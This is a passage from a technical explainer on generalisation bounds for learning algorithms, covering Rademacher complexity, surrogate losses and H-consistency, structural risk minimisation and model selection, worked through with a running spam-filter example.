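| 10 | 40,000 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.047 |

Quadrupling the number of emails halves each term. Offsetting a tenfold increase in W takes a hundred times as many emails. Requiring greater confidence has a much smaller effect. For W = 1 and 10,000 emails, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the last term from 0.027 to 0.035.

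A filter that outputs 0 for every email needs no training and belongs to the class for every W. Its loss is always ln 2, about 0.693, so its excess risk is at most 0.693. With 10,000 emails, the guarantee for the trained filter is 0.47 at W = 10, a modest improvement. Above W = 14.7, the guarantee is worse than 0.693 and has no value.

But a small W limits how well any filter in the class can do. With W = 1, no score exceeds 1, so even the best filter has a risk of at least 0.313 and never assigns a label a probability above 73 per cent. The next section covers how to choose W.

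### Estimating the complexity from random signs

For classes without a formula, we can estimate Rad_n(F) by drawing one set of random signs and searching the class for the function that fits them best. The estimate is the largest average of σ_i f(x_i). If outputs lie between −1 and 1, changing one email and its sign moves this estimate by at most 2/n. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that the estimate misses Rad_n(F) by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/2). This is a theorem of Bartlett and Mendelson, rescaled to match the factor 1/n in our definition. With 10,000 emails, one draw is within about 0.027 of the true value with probability at least 95 per cent.

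The search is easy for linear filters with limited weights, because the largest average is W/n times the length of the signed sum. The result also adapts to the data. If half of the emails have length 1 and half have length 0.1, the estimate for W = 1 is near 0.007 instead of 0.01. But the error margin of 0.027 exceeds both estimates, so the theorem is more useful for richer classes.

For classifiers with outputs of ±1, the average of σ_i f(x_i) is 1 minus twice the fraction of the signs σ_i that f gets wrong. Finding the f that maximizes this average is therefore the same as training a classifier to make the fewest mistakes on coin-toss labels. This problem is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known efficient method always solves it when there are many features. For neural networks the objective is not convex, and training may stop at a function that fits the signs less well than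 another function in the class.

A failed search always underestimates the complexity, so the resulting bound may be false, and we can't tell from the output. Bartlett and Mendelson avoid the problem by building large classes out of simple ones. For example, to estimate the complexity of all weighted votes among a set of simple rules, we need to search only the simple rules. The norm bounds for deep networks, which a later section covers, take a similar approach layer by layer.

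### Several outputs

For a program that sorts mail into K folders, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which generalises the logistic loss. In the vector version of contraction, which Andreas Maurer proves in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, the additional constant is √2:

E sup_f Σ_i σ_i ℓ_i(f(x_i)) ≤ √2 L · E sup_f Σ_i Σ_k σ_ik f_k(x_i)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on email i, σ_ik is the random sign for the k-th score on that email, and L is the most the loss can change per unit of Euclidean distance between two score vectors. For the cross-entropy, L is √2.

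If each folder has its own weight vector, chosen independently of the others, the right-hand side is the sum of K separate complexities. With ten folders, 10,000 emails, X = 1 and weight vectors of length at most 1, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The complexity term of the guarantee is then 2 × √2 × √2 × 0.1 = 0.4, compared with 0.02 for the two-way spam filter.

If the squares of all the weights for all ten folders sum to at most 1, the factor K becomes √K and the term falls from 0.4 to 0.13. The term is smaller because this joint limit makes the class smaller. Ten separate vectors of length 1 have squares that sum to 10, and raising the joint limit to 10 to admit them brings the term back to 0.4.

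Maurer shows that no inequality of this form holds with a universal constant if we simplify it by keeping one sign per email and measuring the length of the signed sum of score vectors.

Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, reduce the factor from K to √K, up to logarithmic terms. They assume that the loss changes by at most L when no single score moves by more than 1, which the cross-entropy satisfies with L = 2. Their bound uses the complexity on the worst possible sample instead of the actual one, and they prove that the improvement requires this change. In their counterexample, the emails fall into K groups, and the k-th score is nonzero only on group k. Each score has low complexity on this sample because it affects so few emails, but the loss combines all K scores.

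In K-means clustering, which groups data around K centres, this improves the bound from order K/√n to about √(K/n), which is a tenfold improvement for 100 clusters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten mail folders there is no gain, because the improvement is a factor of about 3 and the logarithmic factor at 10,000 emails is above 10.

### When the goal is to make fewer mistakes

Everything so far bounds the logistic risk, but users of a spam filter care about how many emails it gets wrong. Because the loss that counts mistakes, called the zero-one loss, has no finite L, training replaces it with a surrogate loss. With u = y f(x), which is positive when the filter is right, the common choices are:

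- the logistic loss, as before;
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), with L = 1;
- the ramp loss, which is 1 for u ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at u = γ and stays there, with L = 1/γ.

The ramp loss is never below the zero-one loss, so the training-loss bound for the ramp loss also bounds the error rate, as Bandeira and colleagues show for linear filters. With W = X = 1, 10,000 emails and γ = 0.1, the error rate is at most the average ramp loss on the training emails plus 0.20 + 0.012. But the ramp loss is flat for confident mistakes, so they contribute no gradient during training. The hinge and logistic losses are convex, which makes them easier to minimise.

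Minimising a convex surrogate can select a bad classifier. Suppose emails have a single feature x, which measures how closely the sender resembles a known contact. Ninety per cent of emails are spam with x = 0.1, and the rest are legitimate with x = 1. The class contains the filters f(x) = wx for every number w. Since x is always positive, a positive w marks every email as spam and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while a negative w marks none as spam and is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

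| Weight w | Hinge risk | Logistic risk | Ramp risk (γ = 0.1) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 0.711 | 0.10 | 10% |
| −0.18 | 0.998 | 0.693 | 0.90 | 90% |
| −1 | 0.990 | 0.701 | 0.90 | 90% |

Within the class, hinge risk is lowest at w = −1 and logistic risk at about w = −0.18, so both losses select a filter that is wrong on 90 per cent of emails. This happens because, near w = 0, a small increase in w reduces the hinge loss on spam at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 but raises it on legitimate mail at a rate of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. More training data would not help, since these are the true risks. The ramp loss with γ = 0.1 selects a positive weight.

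### What H-consistency bounds recover

The failure could not occur if the class contained every function. The logistic loss would then be lowest for a function that is positive at x = 0.1 and negative at x = 1, which makes no mistakes. In the mid-2000s, separate work by Zhang, by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, and by Steinwart showed that many convex losses are Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimising the loss over all functions also minimises the error rate. These results do not cover restricted classes. Long and Servedio found cases in which minimising a Bayes-consistent loss over a restricted class leaves a constant error rate, while minimising an inconsistent loss drives the error rate towards zero.

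In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, where H is their letter for the class F. Let R be the surrogate risk and R₀₁ the error rate. The bounds have the form

R₀₁(f) − inf R₀₁ + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(R(f) − inf R + M)

for every f in the class, where Γ is an increasing concave function that depends on the loss. M and M₀₁ are minimizability gaps, one for each loss. A minimizability gap is the best-in-class risk minus the average loss we would get if we could pick the best member of the class separately for each input. It is never negative and never exceeds the approximation error.

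In the mail example, both the hinge loss and the error rate would be 0 if we could pick w separately for each input, so the gaps are M = 0.99 and M₀₁ = 0.10. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) = t if the class is complete, meaning that its scores at each input cover all real numbers. For the hinge minimiser w = −1, the bound therefore limits the excess error rate to 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and the actual value is 0.80. The bound is fairly sharp, but because M is large, it does not rule out a large excess error rate.

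The gaps vanish in favourable cases. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) gives the example of the realizable case, in which some member of the class fits the problem perfectly. Another example is a class that contains the exact log-odds that an email is spam. If these log-odds are a linear score with W = 1 and every email vector has length exactly 1, both gaps for the logistic loss are 0, and we can insert the Rademacher bound on the excess logistic risk into Γ.

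For the logistic loss, Γ(ε) = √(2ε). The square root arises because a small excess in logistic loss can accompany a much larger excess in error rate. If an email is spam with a probability of 55 per cent, calling it legitimate raises the expected error rate by 0.10, but a score of 0, the boundary between the two labels, raises the expected logistic loss by only 0.005. An excess logistic risk of 0.047 therefore guarantees only that the excess error rate is below 0.31. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would require an excess logistic risk of 0.00005 and, by the formula above, about nine billion emails.

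Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, prove that the square root is unavoidable for smooth losses that curve at a score of zero, and they extend the result to cross-entropy with many classes. They therefore choose among smooth losses mainly by their gaps, not their growth rate. The hinge loss does not curve at a score of zero, and with no gaps about 550,000 emails would be enough for an excess error rate of 0.01. But its gap in the log-odds example is not zero, because the best hinge score for an individual email is usually +1 or −1, and a linear filter with W = 1 reaches those values only for emails that point exactly along its weight vector or directly away from it.

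Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, construct smooth losses with Γ(t) = t. These losses are linear for u between −1 and 1 and smoothly curved beyond that range, so they have no curvature at zero and the square-root result does not apply. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with deliberately corrupted labels, they beat cross-entropy by 2.6 per cent. The theorem assumes a complete class, which excludes linear filters with limited weights. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives bounds for these filters and for networks with one hidden layer, where Γ depends on the weight limits.

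None of these results removes the gaps, which depend on the unknown distribution and are hard to estimate from a sample. Enlarging the class until it contains every function does remove them, but the Rademacher complexity then rises to that of the memorising classifier. For a class of limited size, the training-loss bound with the ramp loss avoids the gaps and limits the error rate directly, but it does not compare the filter with the most accurate one in the class.

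## How is one of several nested families chosen, and what does the choice guarantee?

The guarantee for linear spam filters depends on the choice of W, the limit on the length of the weight vector. Each value of W gives a family of filters. These families are nested, since every weight vector of length at most 1 also has length at most 2.

As the family grows, the approximation error falls or stays the same, because the best-in-class risk is an infimum over the family, and an infimum over a larger set cannot be higher. The complexity term of the guarantee rises or stays the same, because the Rademacher complexity is an average of suprema over the family, and a supremum over a larger set cannot be lower. A family can sometimes grow without raising the complexity. For example, adding all weighted averages of its members to a class leaves the complexity unchanged, as noted in the section on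 numbers, and may lower the best-in-class risk. In most cases, however, the approximation error falls while the complexity term rises, and their sum is smallest for a family of intermediate size.

### Five limits on the weights

Suppose that every email vector has length at most 1, and that someone who knows the distribution of emails has computed the lowest logistic risk in each of five families. The numbers in the second column are invented. The complexity term is 2W/√n because L = 1 for the logistic loss.

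| W | Best-in-class risk | Complexity term, n = 10,000 | Sum | Complexity term, n = 1,000,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.004 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.428 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.406 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.412 |

Each sum is an upper limit on the expected risk of the filter trained in that family. With 10,000 emails, W = 4 has the lowest sum. The sum for W = 16 is 0.70, which is higher than the risk of 0.693 for a filter that gives every email a score of 0. With a million emails, W = 8 has the lowest sum. The W with the lowest sum increases with the number of emails: it changes from 1 to 2 at about 800 emails, to 4 at about 4,400, to 8 at about 71,000 and to 16 at about 2.6 million.

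The choice of W also depends on which guarantee we want. The bound that holds with 95 per cent probability has an extra term, which for the logistic loss also grows with W. With 10,000 emails this term adds about 0.027W, and the total is then lowest at W = 2.

### Structural risk minimisation

The best-in-class risks in the second column of the table are unknown. We know the training loss of the filter fitted in each family, but it cannot replace the best-in-class risk on its own. Training loss can only fall as the family grows, so choosing by it always selects the largest family.

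Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis described in 1974, adds a complexity penalty to each family's training loss and selects the family with the smallest total. *Oracle inequalities for computationally adaptive model selection* (Agarwal, Bartlett and Duchi, 2012) uses the nested families of our example as an illustration, with the same penalty of 2W/√n. Suppose the five filters trained on 10,000 emails have training losses of 0.54, 0.47, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Adding the penalties gives 0.56, 0.51, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.62, so the method selects W = 4.

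For any one family fixed in advance, the penalised training loss is, up to a small random error, an upper limit on the risk of the trained filter. But picking the smallest of many such limits favours those that came out too low by chance, just as picking the best of 1,000 guessing filters favoured the luckiest. If each limit fails with a probability of 1 per cent, the probability that at least one of five fails can be as high as 5 per cent, and for an infinite list of families this argument gives no useful bound. Increasing the penalty slightly for families further down the list solves this problem.

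### The price of choosing after seeing the data

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, work out what this extra term must be. Their theorem covers any penalty built from an estimate of risk, including penalties based on Rademacher complexity.

Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let f̂_k be the empirical risk minimiser in family F_k. Suppose that we can compute from the data an estimate U_k of the risk of f̂_k that is seldom much too low:

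P(R(f̂_k) > U_k + ε) ≤ c exp(−2mε²)

for every family k and every ε > 0. The number m says how precise the estimate is, and it often equals the sample size or a fraction of it. Give each family the score

S_k = U_k + √(ln k / m)

and select the family K with the lowest score. The penalty that this rule adds to the training loss is C_k = S_k − R̂(f̂_k). The theorem states that

E R(f̂_K) ≤ min over k of [ inf over F_k of R(f) + E C_k ] + √((1 + ln 2c)/(2m))

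The expression in brackets is the same kind of sum as in the table, a best-in-class risk plus a complexity penalty. The selected filter's risk is therefore nearly as low as the smallest sum, even though the selection rule doesn't use the best-in-class risks. Statisticians call such a result an oracle inequality because it compares the method with an imaginary adviser who knows the best family in advance.

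The proof has two steps, and the first shows that the selected filter's risk is seldom far above its own score. If it is more than ε above, then the trained filter of at least one family k has a risk more than ε above S_k. For a given k, the assumption limits the probability of this to

c exp(−2m(ε + √(ln k / m))²) ≤ (c/k²) exp(−2mε²)

The inequality holds because squaring the bracket produces ε², ln k / m and a positive cross term, which we drop. The sum of 1/k² over all k is about 1.64, so the total probability is below 2c exp(−2mε²), even for infinitely many families. Integrating over ε shows that on average the risk exceeds the score by at most √((1 + ln 2c)/(2m)). (The paper prints ln c where this calculation gives ln 2c. For c = 1 and m = 10,000 the difference is between 0.007 and 0.009.)

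The second step shows that the lowest score is itself low. It is at most S_k for any family k that we care to name, and

S_k = R̂(f̂_k) + C_k ≤ R̂(f*_k) + C_k

where f*_k is the best filter in F_k. The inequality holds because f̂_k has the smallest training loss in its family. As in the derivation of the guarantee, the training loss of f*_k has an expected value equal to the best-in-class risk. Adding the two steps gives the theorem.

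The extra term √(ln k / m) accounts for choosing the family after seeing the data. It grows very slowly with k. With m = 10,000, it is 0.010 for the third family on the list, 0.026 for the thousandth and 0.037 for the millionth. The term has this form because the proof gives family k a share of the total failure probability proportional to 1/k². Other shares p_k would also work as long as their sum is finite, and the term would then be √(ln(1/p_k)/(2m)). A team that expects a certain family to be chosen can make its term smaller by giving it a larger share, provided that the team decides this before it sees the data.

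The five families in the table do not quite fit the theorem, because the range of the logistic loss is W, which differs between them. Multiplying each family's selection penalty by its own range repairs the proof for a short list like this one. At 10,000 emails, the penalty is then 0.017 for W = 2 and 0.042 for W = 4, and the last term is about 0.02. The bracketed expression is 0.537 for W = 2 and 0.542 for W = 4, so the guarantee for the selected filter is about 0.56, compared with 0.50 for someone who knew beforehand to use W = 4.

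The guarantee concerns the risk of the selected filter, not which family is selected. If W = 4 is selected, proving that the filter trained there beats every filter in the W = 1 family takes a separate argument. The guarantee also does not rule out a result much better than 0.56, since nested families allow faster rates under extra conditions.

### Training fewer families

The method requires training a filter in every family, and with large data sets there may not be enough computing time to use all the emails. Agarwal and colleagues study the case in which families differ in the number of features d and processing one email takes time proportional to d. If a team divides its computing time equally among K families, each filter trains on only 1/K of the emails it could have used with all the computing time. Penalties of the form √(d/n) then grow by a factor of √K.

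Because the families are nested, the team does not have to train in all of them. For each of the multiples 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it trains only in the largest family whose penalty is at most that multiple of the smallest family's penalty. Any family it skips lies inside one it uses. The larger family's best-in-class risk is no higher, and its penalty is at most about twice as large. The number of families to train in grows only with the logarithm of the computing budget. The limits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the table form such a grid. If the ideal limit were W = 3, using W = 4 would raise the penalty at 10,000 emails from 0.06 to 0.08.

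### Penalties estimated from the sample

To use the theorem with Rademacher complexity, we need an estimate U_k that satisfies its assumption. If we know the complexity, or an upper limit such as WX/√n, the training-loss bound supplies one:

U_k = R̂(f̂_k) + 2L·Rad_n(F_k)

For losses between 0 and 1, the assumption holds with c = 1 and m = n by McDiarmid's inequality. The penalty is the guarantee's complexity term plus √(ln k / n).

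If we do not know the complexity, we can use its empirical version. Bartlett and colleagues prove a selection theorem for penalties of this kind. We apply McDiarmid's inequality once, to the difference between the largest generalisation gap G in the family and twice the empirical complexity of its losses. Replacing one email changes G by at most 1/n and twice the empirical complexity by at most 2/n, so the difference changes by at most 3/n. Symmetrisation shows that the expected difference is at most zero. The assumption then holds with m = n/9. The term added for choosing family k rises to 3√(ln k / n), which is 0.031 for the third family at 10,000 emails, and the last term of the theorem rises from 0.009 to 0.028.

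They also propose a penalty called the maximum discrepancy. Split the training sample into two halves, and find the classifier in the family for which the error rate on the first half exceeds the error rate on the second half by the most. That largest difference, D, is the penalty. Computing it takes no new algorithm: flip all the labels in the first half and train as usual. A classifier that is often wrong about the original labels in the first half is often right about the flipped ones, and

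D = 1 − 2 × (smallest error rate on the half-flipped sample)

D is 0.08 if the best classifier in the family misclassifies 46 per cent of the half-flipped sample, and 1 if the family can fit any labels.

The expected value of D is at least the expected value of G, without the factor 2 that accompanies Rademacher complexity, because D does not split the difference between the two halves. For the earlier class of two filters with constant losses of 0 and 1, symmetrisation gave an upper limit of 0.375, while the maximum discrepancy is 0, the exact answer. The amount that selection adds to the bound is the same as before, since replacing one email changes D by at most 2/n and m is again n/9.

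### Experiments with intervals on a line

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) evaluates selection rules on a problem in which the true risk can be computed and training error can be minimised exactly. Inputs are random points between 0 and 1. The interval splits into 100 equal segments whose labels alternate, and each training label flips with some fixed probability, the noise rate. Family F_d contains all classifiers that switch label at most d times, so the ideal family is near d = 100. An efficient algorithm finds the classifier with the fewest training errors in each family.

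They compared three rules. One was a version of structural risk minimisation with a penalty based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension. Another, the minimum description length principle, selects the classifier that minimises the total length of the code describing it and its mistakes. The third, the hold-out method, trains a classifier in every family on nine tenths of the examples and selects the one with the lowest error on the remaining tenth.

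At a noise rate of 0.2, minimum description length had the lowest risk below about 1,000 examples, and structural risk minimisation had the lowest from about 1,000 to 2,500. Beyond that, these two rules and the hold-out rule had similar risk. The penalty for structural risk minimisation was too large for small samples, so it chose too few switches. Halving the penalty improved the results on small samples but caused overfitting on larger ones. Minimum description length chose too many switches because, over a wide range of sample sizes, it picked the simplest classifier that fit every training label, including the noisy ones. With 2,000 examples, such a classifier needs nearly 680 switches. The hold-out rule was never the best, but it stayed close to the best rule.

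Penalties based on Rademacher complexity or the maximum discrepancy can also be too large, because they account for the worst gap in the family, while the trained classifier's own gap may be much smaller. The choice of family can still be good, since it depends only on where the penalised loss is lowest. When there is little noise, a classifier with too few intervals makes many more training errors than one with enough, and a moderately inflated penalty does not outweigh the difference. An inflated penalty does more harm to a numerical bound on the risk, because the bound increases by the full excess.

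### A fixed penalty or a hold-out set

Kearns and colleagues also prove that the weakness of fixed penalties is general. They consider every rule that minimises some increasing function of the training error and d/n, where d is the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and n is the sample size. For any n, there are two problems such that every rule of this type has, on at least one of them, a risk that exceeds the best achievable by at least a constant that does not depend on n.

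In one problem, every true label is negative and the observed labels are noisy. The best classifier never switches its prediction, but each additional switch lowers the training error. In a second problem, the training error stays flat as the family grows, and only a very large family contains a good classifier. Small families have at least as high a training error in the noisy problem as in the flat one. If a rule uses only training error and family complexity, and it rejects the small families for the very large one in the flat problem, it must therefore also reject them in the noisy problem, where they are the right choice. A hold-out set leads to a good choice in both problems.

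This theorem does not cover penalties based on the sample, because two families with the same dimension can have different Rademacher complexities on the actual inputs. The theorem therefore does not prove that such penalties fail, but it does not follow that they succeed.

Kearns and colleagues prove a bound for the hold-out rule when a fraction γ of the n examples is held out. With high probability, the risk of the selected classifier is at most what any other selection method would achieve with the remaining (1 − γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n)/(γn)), provided the other method never selects a family of extremely high complexity. The bound is weak only when training on the held-out examples as well would greatly reduce the risk, for instance if the risk in some family drops suddenly from near one half to near zero just as the sample reaches its full size.

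The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers both hold-out sets and estimated complexities, so we can compare what each adds to the bound for choosing family k. For a hold-out set, U_k is the average loss of f̂_k on the m held-out examples, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the assumption with c = 1. If m = n/10, the added term is √(10 ln k / n), or about 3.2√(ln k / n), which is close to the 3√(ln k / n) for an estimated complexity. But the hold-out rule replaces the worst-case gap of the family with the actual gap of the trained filter, which is often far smaller. In theory, a hold-out set is therefore better for choosing a family, unless data are so scarce that losing a tenth of them makes a real difference. The Rademacher penalty leaves all the examples for training and also helps us understand why a family was too large for the sample.

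### Who picks the sequence of families?

The theorem applies to any list of families fixed before anyone sees the data. In our example, the families were balls of weight vectors around zero. Small weights look like a natural definition of simplicity, and the factor W in the complexity bound seems to confirm this.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that adding the same function g to every member of a class leaves its Rademacher complexity unchanged. This is because g adds the same amount, (1/n) Σ_i σ_i g(x_i), to every member's average, and the expected value of this amount is zero. The class of filters whose weight vectors lie within a distance of 1 from some vector w₀ therefore has the same complexity as the class of filters within a distance of 1 from zero. The complexity depends on the radius of the ball but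 not on its centre.

Suppose a team trained last year's filter on other emails, and its weight vector w₀ has length 10 and a risk of 0.40 on current mail. The family of weight vectors within distance 1 of w₀ contains w₀, so its best-in-class risk is at most 0.40. With 10,000 emails its complexity term is 0.02, so the expected risk of the newly trained filter is at most 0.42, which is lower than every sum for 10,000 emails in the table. The bound also holds for a ball around a useless w₀, but the best-in-class risk there would be high.

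Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example in which the choice of sequence decides everything. The task is to learn a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another, with arithmetic modulo 19, which means that only the remainder after division by 19 counts. There are three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x and predict that 0 goes to 0. But the function

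f₂(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

also fits all three observations, and it sends 0 to 9.

Both functions belong to the class of cubic polynomials, which has 19⁴ = 130,321 members and is large enough to overfit three observations. The usual advice is to choose a smaller class. The linear functions a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 members that includes f₁, and the functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form another class of 361 members that includes f₂. Every bound based on the number of members is therefore the same for both small classes. The second class is the first with x³ − 4x² added to each member.

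Either small class, followed by all cubics, makes a valid nested sequence for structural risk minimisation. With three observations, one sequence leads to f₁ and the other to f₂. The leading terms of the class around f₂ come from a function built to fit the data, and the theorem does not allow building a class after seeing the observations. It would still apply to the same class if somebody had proposed it beforehand.

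Preferring low degree is not a safe general rule either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it fails badly on the function that maps 0 through 9 to 0 and 10 through 18 to 10, which is simple in another sense. Learning from past problems which sequence of families works has the same difficulty. Past problems are themselves a training set, and by the same counting argument they imply nothing about the next problem without some further assumption.

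### One large class with a soft preference

Instead of choosing among small classes, Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* for using one very flexible class with a soft preference, which ranks solutions without excluding any. The recurring example is a high-degree polynomial whose coefficients carry a penalty that grows with the power of x. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, and higher powers are used only if they are needed to fit the data. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with an unpenalised one of the same degree and a polynomial of degree 2, on three problems and a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both in every case.

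The supporting bound applies to a countable class. Before seeing the data, we assign each member h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + B·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The bound depends on the weight P of the particular predictor, not on the size of the class. The weight can be based on the length of the predictor's description. A filter that fits in a 1,000-bit file has ln(1/P) of about 707, including a small term for encoding the length. For a loss range of 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 0.19 to the filter's training loss with 10,000 emails and 0.02 with a million.

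This is the same technique as the penalty √(ln k / m) in structural risk minimisation. If each family held a single predictor h and had the share p_k = P(h), the penalty would match the term for P(h). Wilson accepts that structural risk minimisation is one way to express a soft preference but considers it narrower, since people typically use it to limit the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension and rarely to justify classes of unlimited flexibility.

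Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a soft preference in a class containing everything prevents underfitting, but prevents overfitting only if the preference happens to suit the problem. In their view, a small class prevents overfitting but prevents underfitting only if the class happens to suit the problem, and no known method provably avoids both. Wilson cites evidence that neural networks and real data share a bias towards simple patterns. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that simplicity depends on the language used for descriptions, and that appealing to past success brings back the problem of how to learn from past problems. They propose favouring predictors with short programs, given all the information already available to the learner. They prove that the resulting ideal predictor does almost as well as any rival whose code does not already contain information about the data, but no computer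 can run it exactly.

The functions modulo 19 show how far each position is correct. Suppose the true function is f₁, but somebody gives half of the total weight to the 361 functions in the class around f₂ and spreads the other half over the remaining cubics. We draw 100 inputs at random, with repetition, from the 19 possible ones. The bound adds 0.22 to the training error of f₂ and 0.28 to that of f₁, so the wrong preference puts f₁ at a disadvantage of 0.06. But f₂ agrees with f₁ on only 3 of the 19 inputs, so its training error is around 0.84, and f₁ has a much lower bound. A learner restricted to the class around f₂ would have an error rate of at least 16/19, or 84 per cent, however many examples it received. With only the three original observations, the preference determines which function is chosen, and both bounds are above 1.

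A mistaken soft preference makes the bound loose, while a mistaken restriction leaves an approximation error that no amount of data removes. This favours Wilson's recommendation, but it only works when the true function has a reasonable weight. Since the weights sum to at most 1, no more than 1,000 functions can have a weight of 1/1,000 or above, while there are 2 to the power of a million ways to label a million different emails. Any preference can therefore give only a tiny fraction of these labellings a reasonable weight, and whether a good spam filter is among them depends on what spam is like.

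## When does the bound prove that a learned predictor beats every model in a smaller class?

Structural risk minimisation selects a filter whose risk is close to the smallest sum of best-in-class risk and penalty, but it does not show that this filter is better than every filter in a smaller family. Suppose a company uses a simple spam filter that its staff understand, and is considering a more flexible one. Testing both on fresh email shows which of the two is better, but not whether more data would have produced a simple filter as good as the flexible one. No amount of data could do so if the flexible filter has a lower risk than every filter in the simple family.

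Let G now stand for a class of predictors inside F, instead of the largest generalisation gap, as it did in the proof of the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee limits the excess risk of f̂, the empirical risk minimiser over F, to

ε = 2L·Rad_n(F) + B·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

No member of G has a risk below the infimum over G. Therefore, if

inf over G of R(g) − inf over F of R(f) > ε

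then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned predictor has a lower risk than every member of G at once. We can call the left side the separation gap. The Rademacher complexity of G does not appear in the condition, because the comparison is with the best member of G, which nobody has to find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the gap is smaller than ε, f̂ may still beat all of G, but the bound does not prove it.

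### How many emails it takes

In the invented risk table for the five weight limits, the best filter with W = 1 has a risk of 0.55 and the best with W = 8 has a risk of 0.39, so the gap is 0.16. For the logistic loss and email vectors of length at most 1, the complexity term for W = 8 is 16/√n. It falls below 0.16 when n exceeds 10,000. From then on, the expected risk of the trained filter is below 0.55, although an unlucky training sample could still produce a worse filter. For a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence we need

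(8/√n) · (2 + √(2 ln 40)) < 0.16

which requires about 55,600 emails. The same calculation for the other families gives:

| Larger family | Gap to W = 1 | Emails needed in expectation | Emails needed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 2 | 0.07 | 3,300 | 18,200 |
| W = 4 | 0.13 | 3,800 | 21,100 |
| W = 8 | 0.16 | 10,000 | 55,600 |
| W = 16 | 0.17 | 35,400 | 197,000 |

The required number of emails grows with the square of the ratio of W to the gap. The family with the lowest best-in-class risk therefore needs the most emails, and W = 2 needs the fewest, although it improves least on W = 1. Because the best filters with W = 4 and W = 8 differ in risk by only 0.03, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the trained W = 8 filter beats every W = 4 filter takes about 1.6 million emails.

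### What the data can certify

The condition contains two unknown best-in-class risks. But to show that f̂ beats every model in G, we need only a lower bound on the best-in-class risk of G that exceeds an upper bound on the risk of f̂, and we can compute both bounds from data.

The lower limit comes from the training loss of ĝ, the empirical risk minimiser in G. The derivation of the guarantee bounded the sampling error of f*, and the same step applies to g*, the best member of G. With probability at least 1 − δ,

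R̂(ĝ) ≤ R̂(g*) ≤ R(g*) + B_G·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where B_G is the loss range for predictors in G. Subtracting the last term from the training loss of ĝ gives a lower confidence bound on the best-in-class risk of G. There is no complexity term, because overfitting can only push the training loss down, which makes the lower bound more cautious.

We get the upper limit by measuring the average loss of f̂ on m test emails not used in training and adding B_F·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), where B_F is the loss range for F. Suppose we have 10,000 training emails and 10,000 test emails, and allow each limit a failure probability of 2.5 per cent. The lowest training loss for W = 1 is 0.545, and the trained W = 8 filter has a test loss of 0.41.

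- Every W = 1 filter has a risk of at least 0.545 − 0.014 = 0.531.
- The trained W = 8 filter has a risk of at most 0.41 + 0.109 = 0.519.

With 95 per cent confidence, the trained filter therefore beats every filter with W = 1. Showing this took 20,000 emails instead of 55,600, because the test set replaces the worst-case Rademacher term. The second margin is eight times the first because a W = 8 filter could have a loss of about 8 on a single email.

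The training loss of ĝ must be the true minimum. If the training algorithm stops at a loss of 0.60 when the minimum is 0.545, the lower limit is invalid. For linear filters we can subtract the certified optimisation error, but neural networks usually have no such certificate.

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, study lower limits of this kind that hold for every data distribution. If the loss is never negative but has no upper limit, Markov's inequality shows that δ times the minimum training loss is a valid lower limit. This is very loose. For losses between 0 and B they prove a much better one, which is at least

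R̂(ĝ) − √(2B·R̂(ĝ)·ln(1/δ)/n)

This bound is tighter than the Hoeffding version when the training loss is below a quarter of B. Suppose the best classifier in G misclassifies 2 per cent of 10,000 training emails. At δ = 0.025, this bound gives a lower limit of 1.6 per cent on the best error rate in G, compared with 0.6 per cent from the Hoeffding version and 0.05 per cent from the Markov version.

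Müller and colleagues also point out that a lower limit on the best-in-class risk of F itself bounds how far f̂ can be from the best model in F. If f̂ is nearly optimal in F but still not good enough, we need a richer class, whereas if it is far from optimal, more data may be enough.

### When the smaller class can fit the sample

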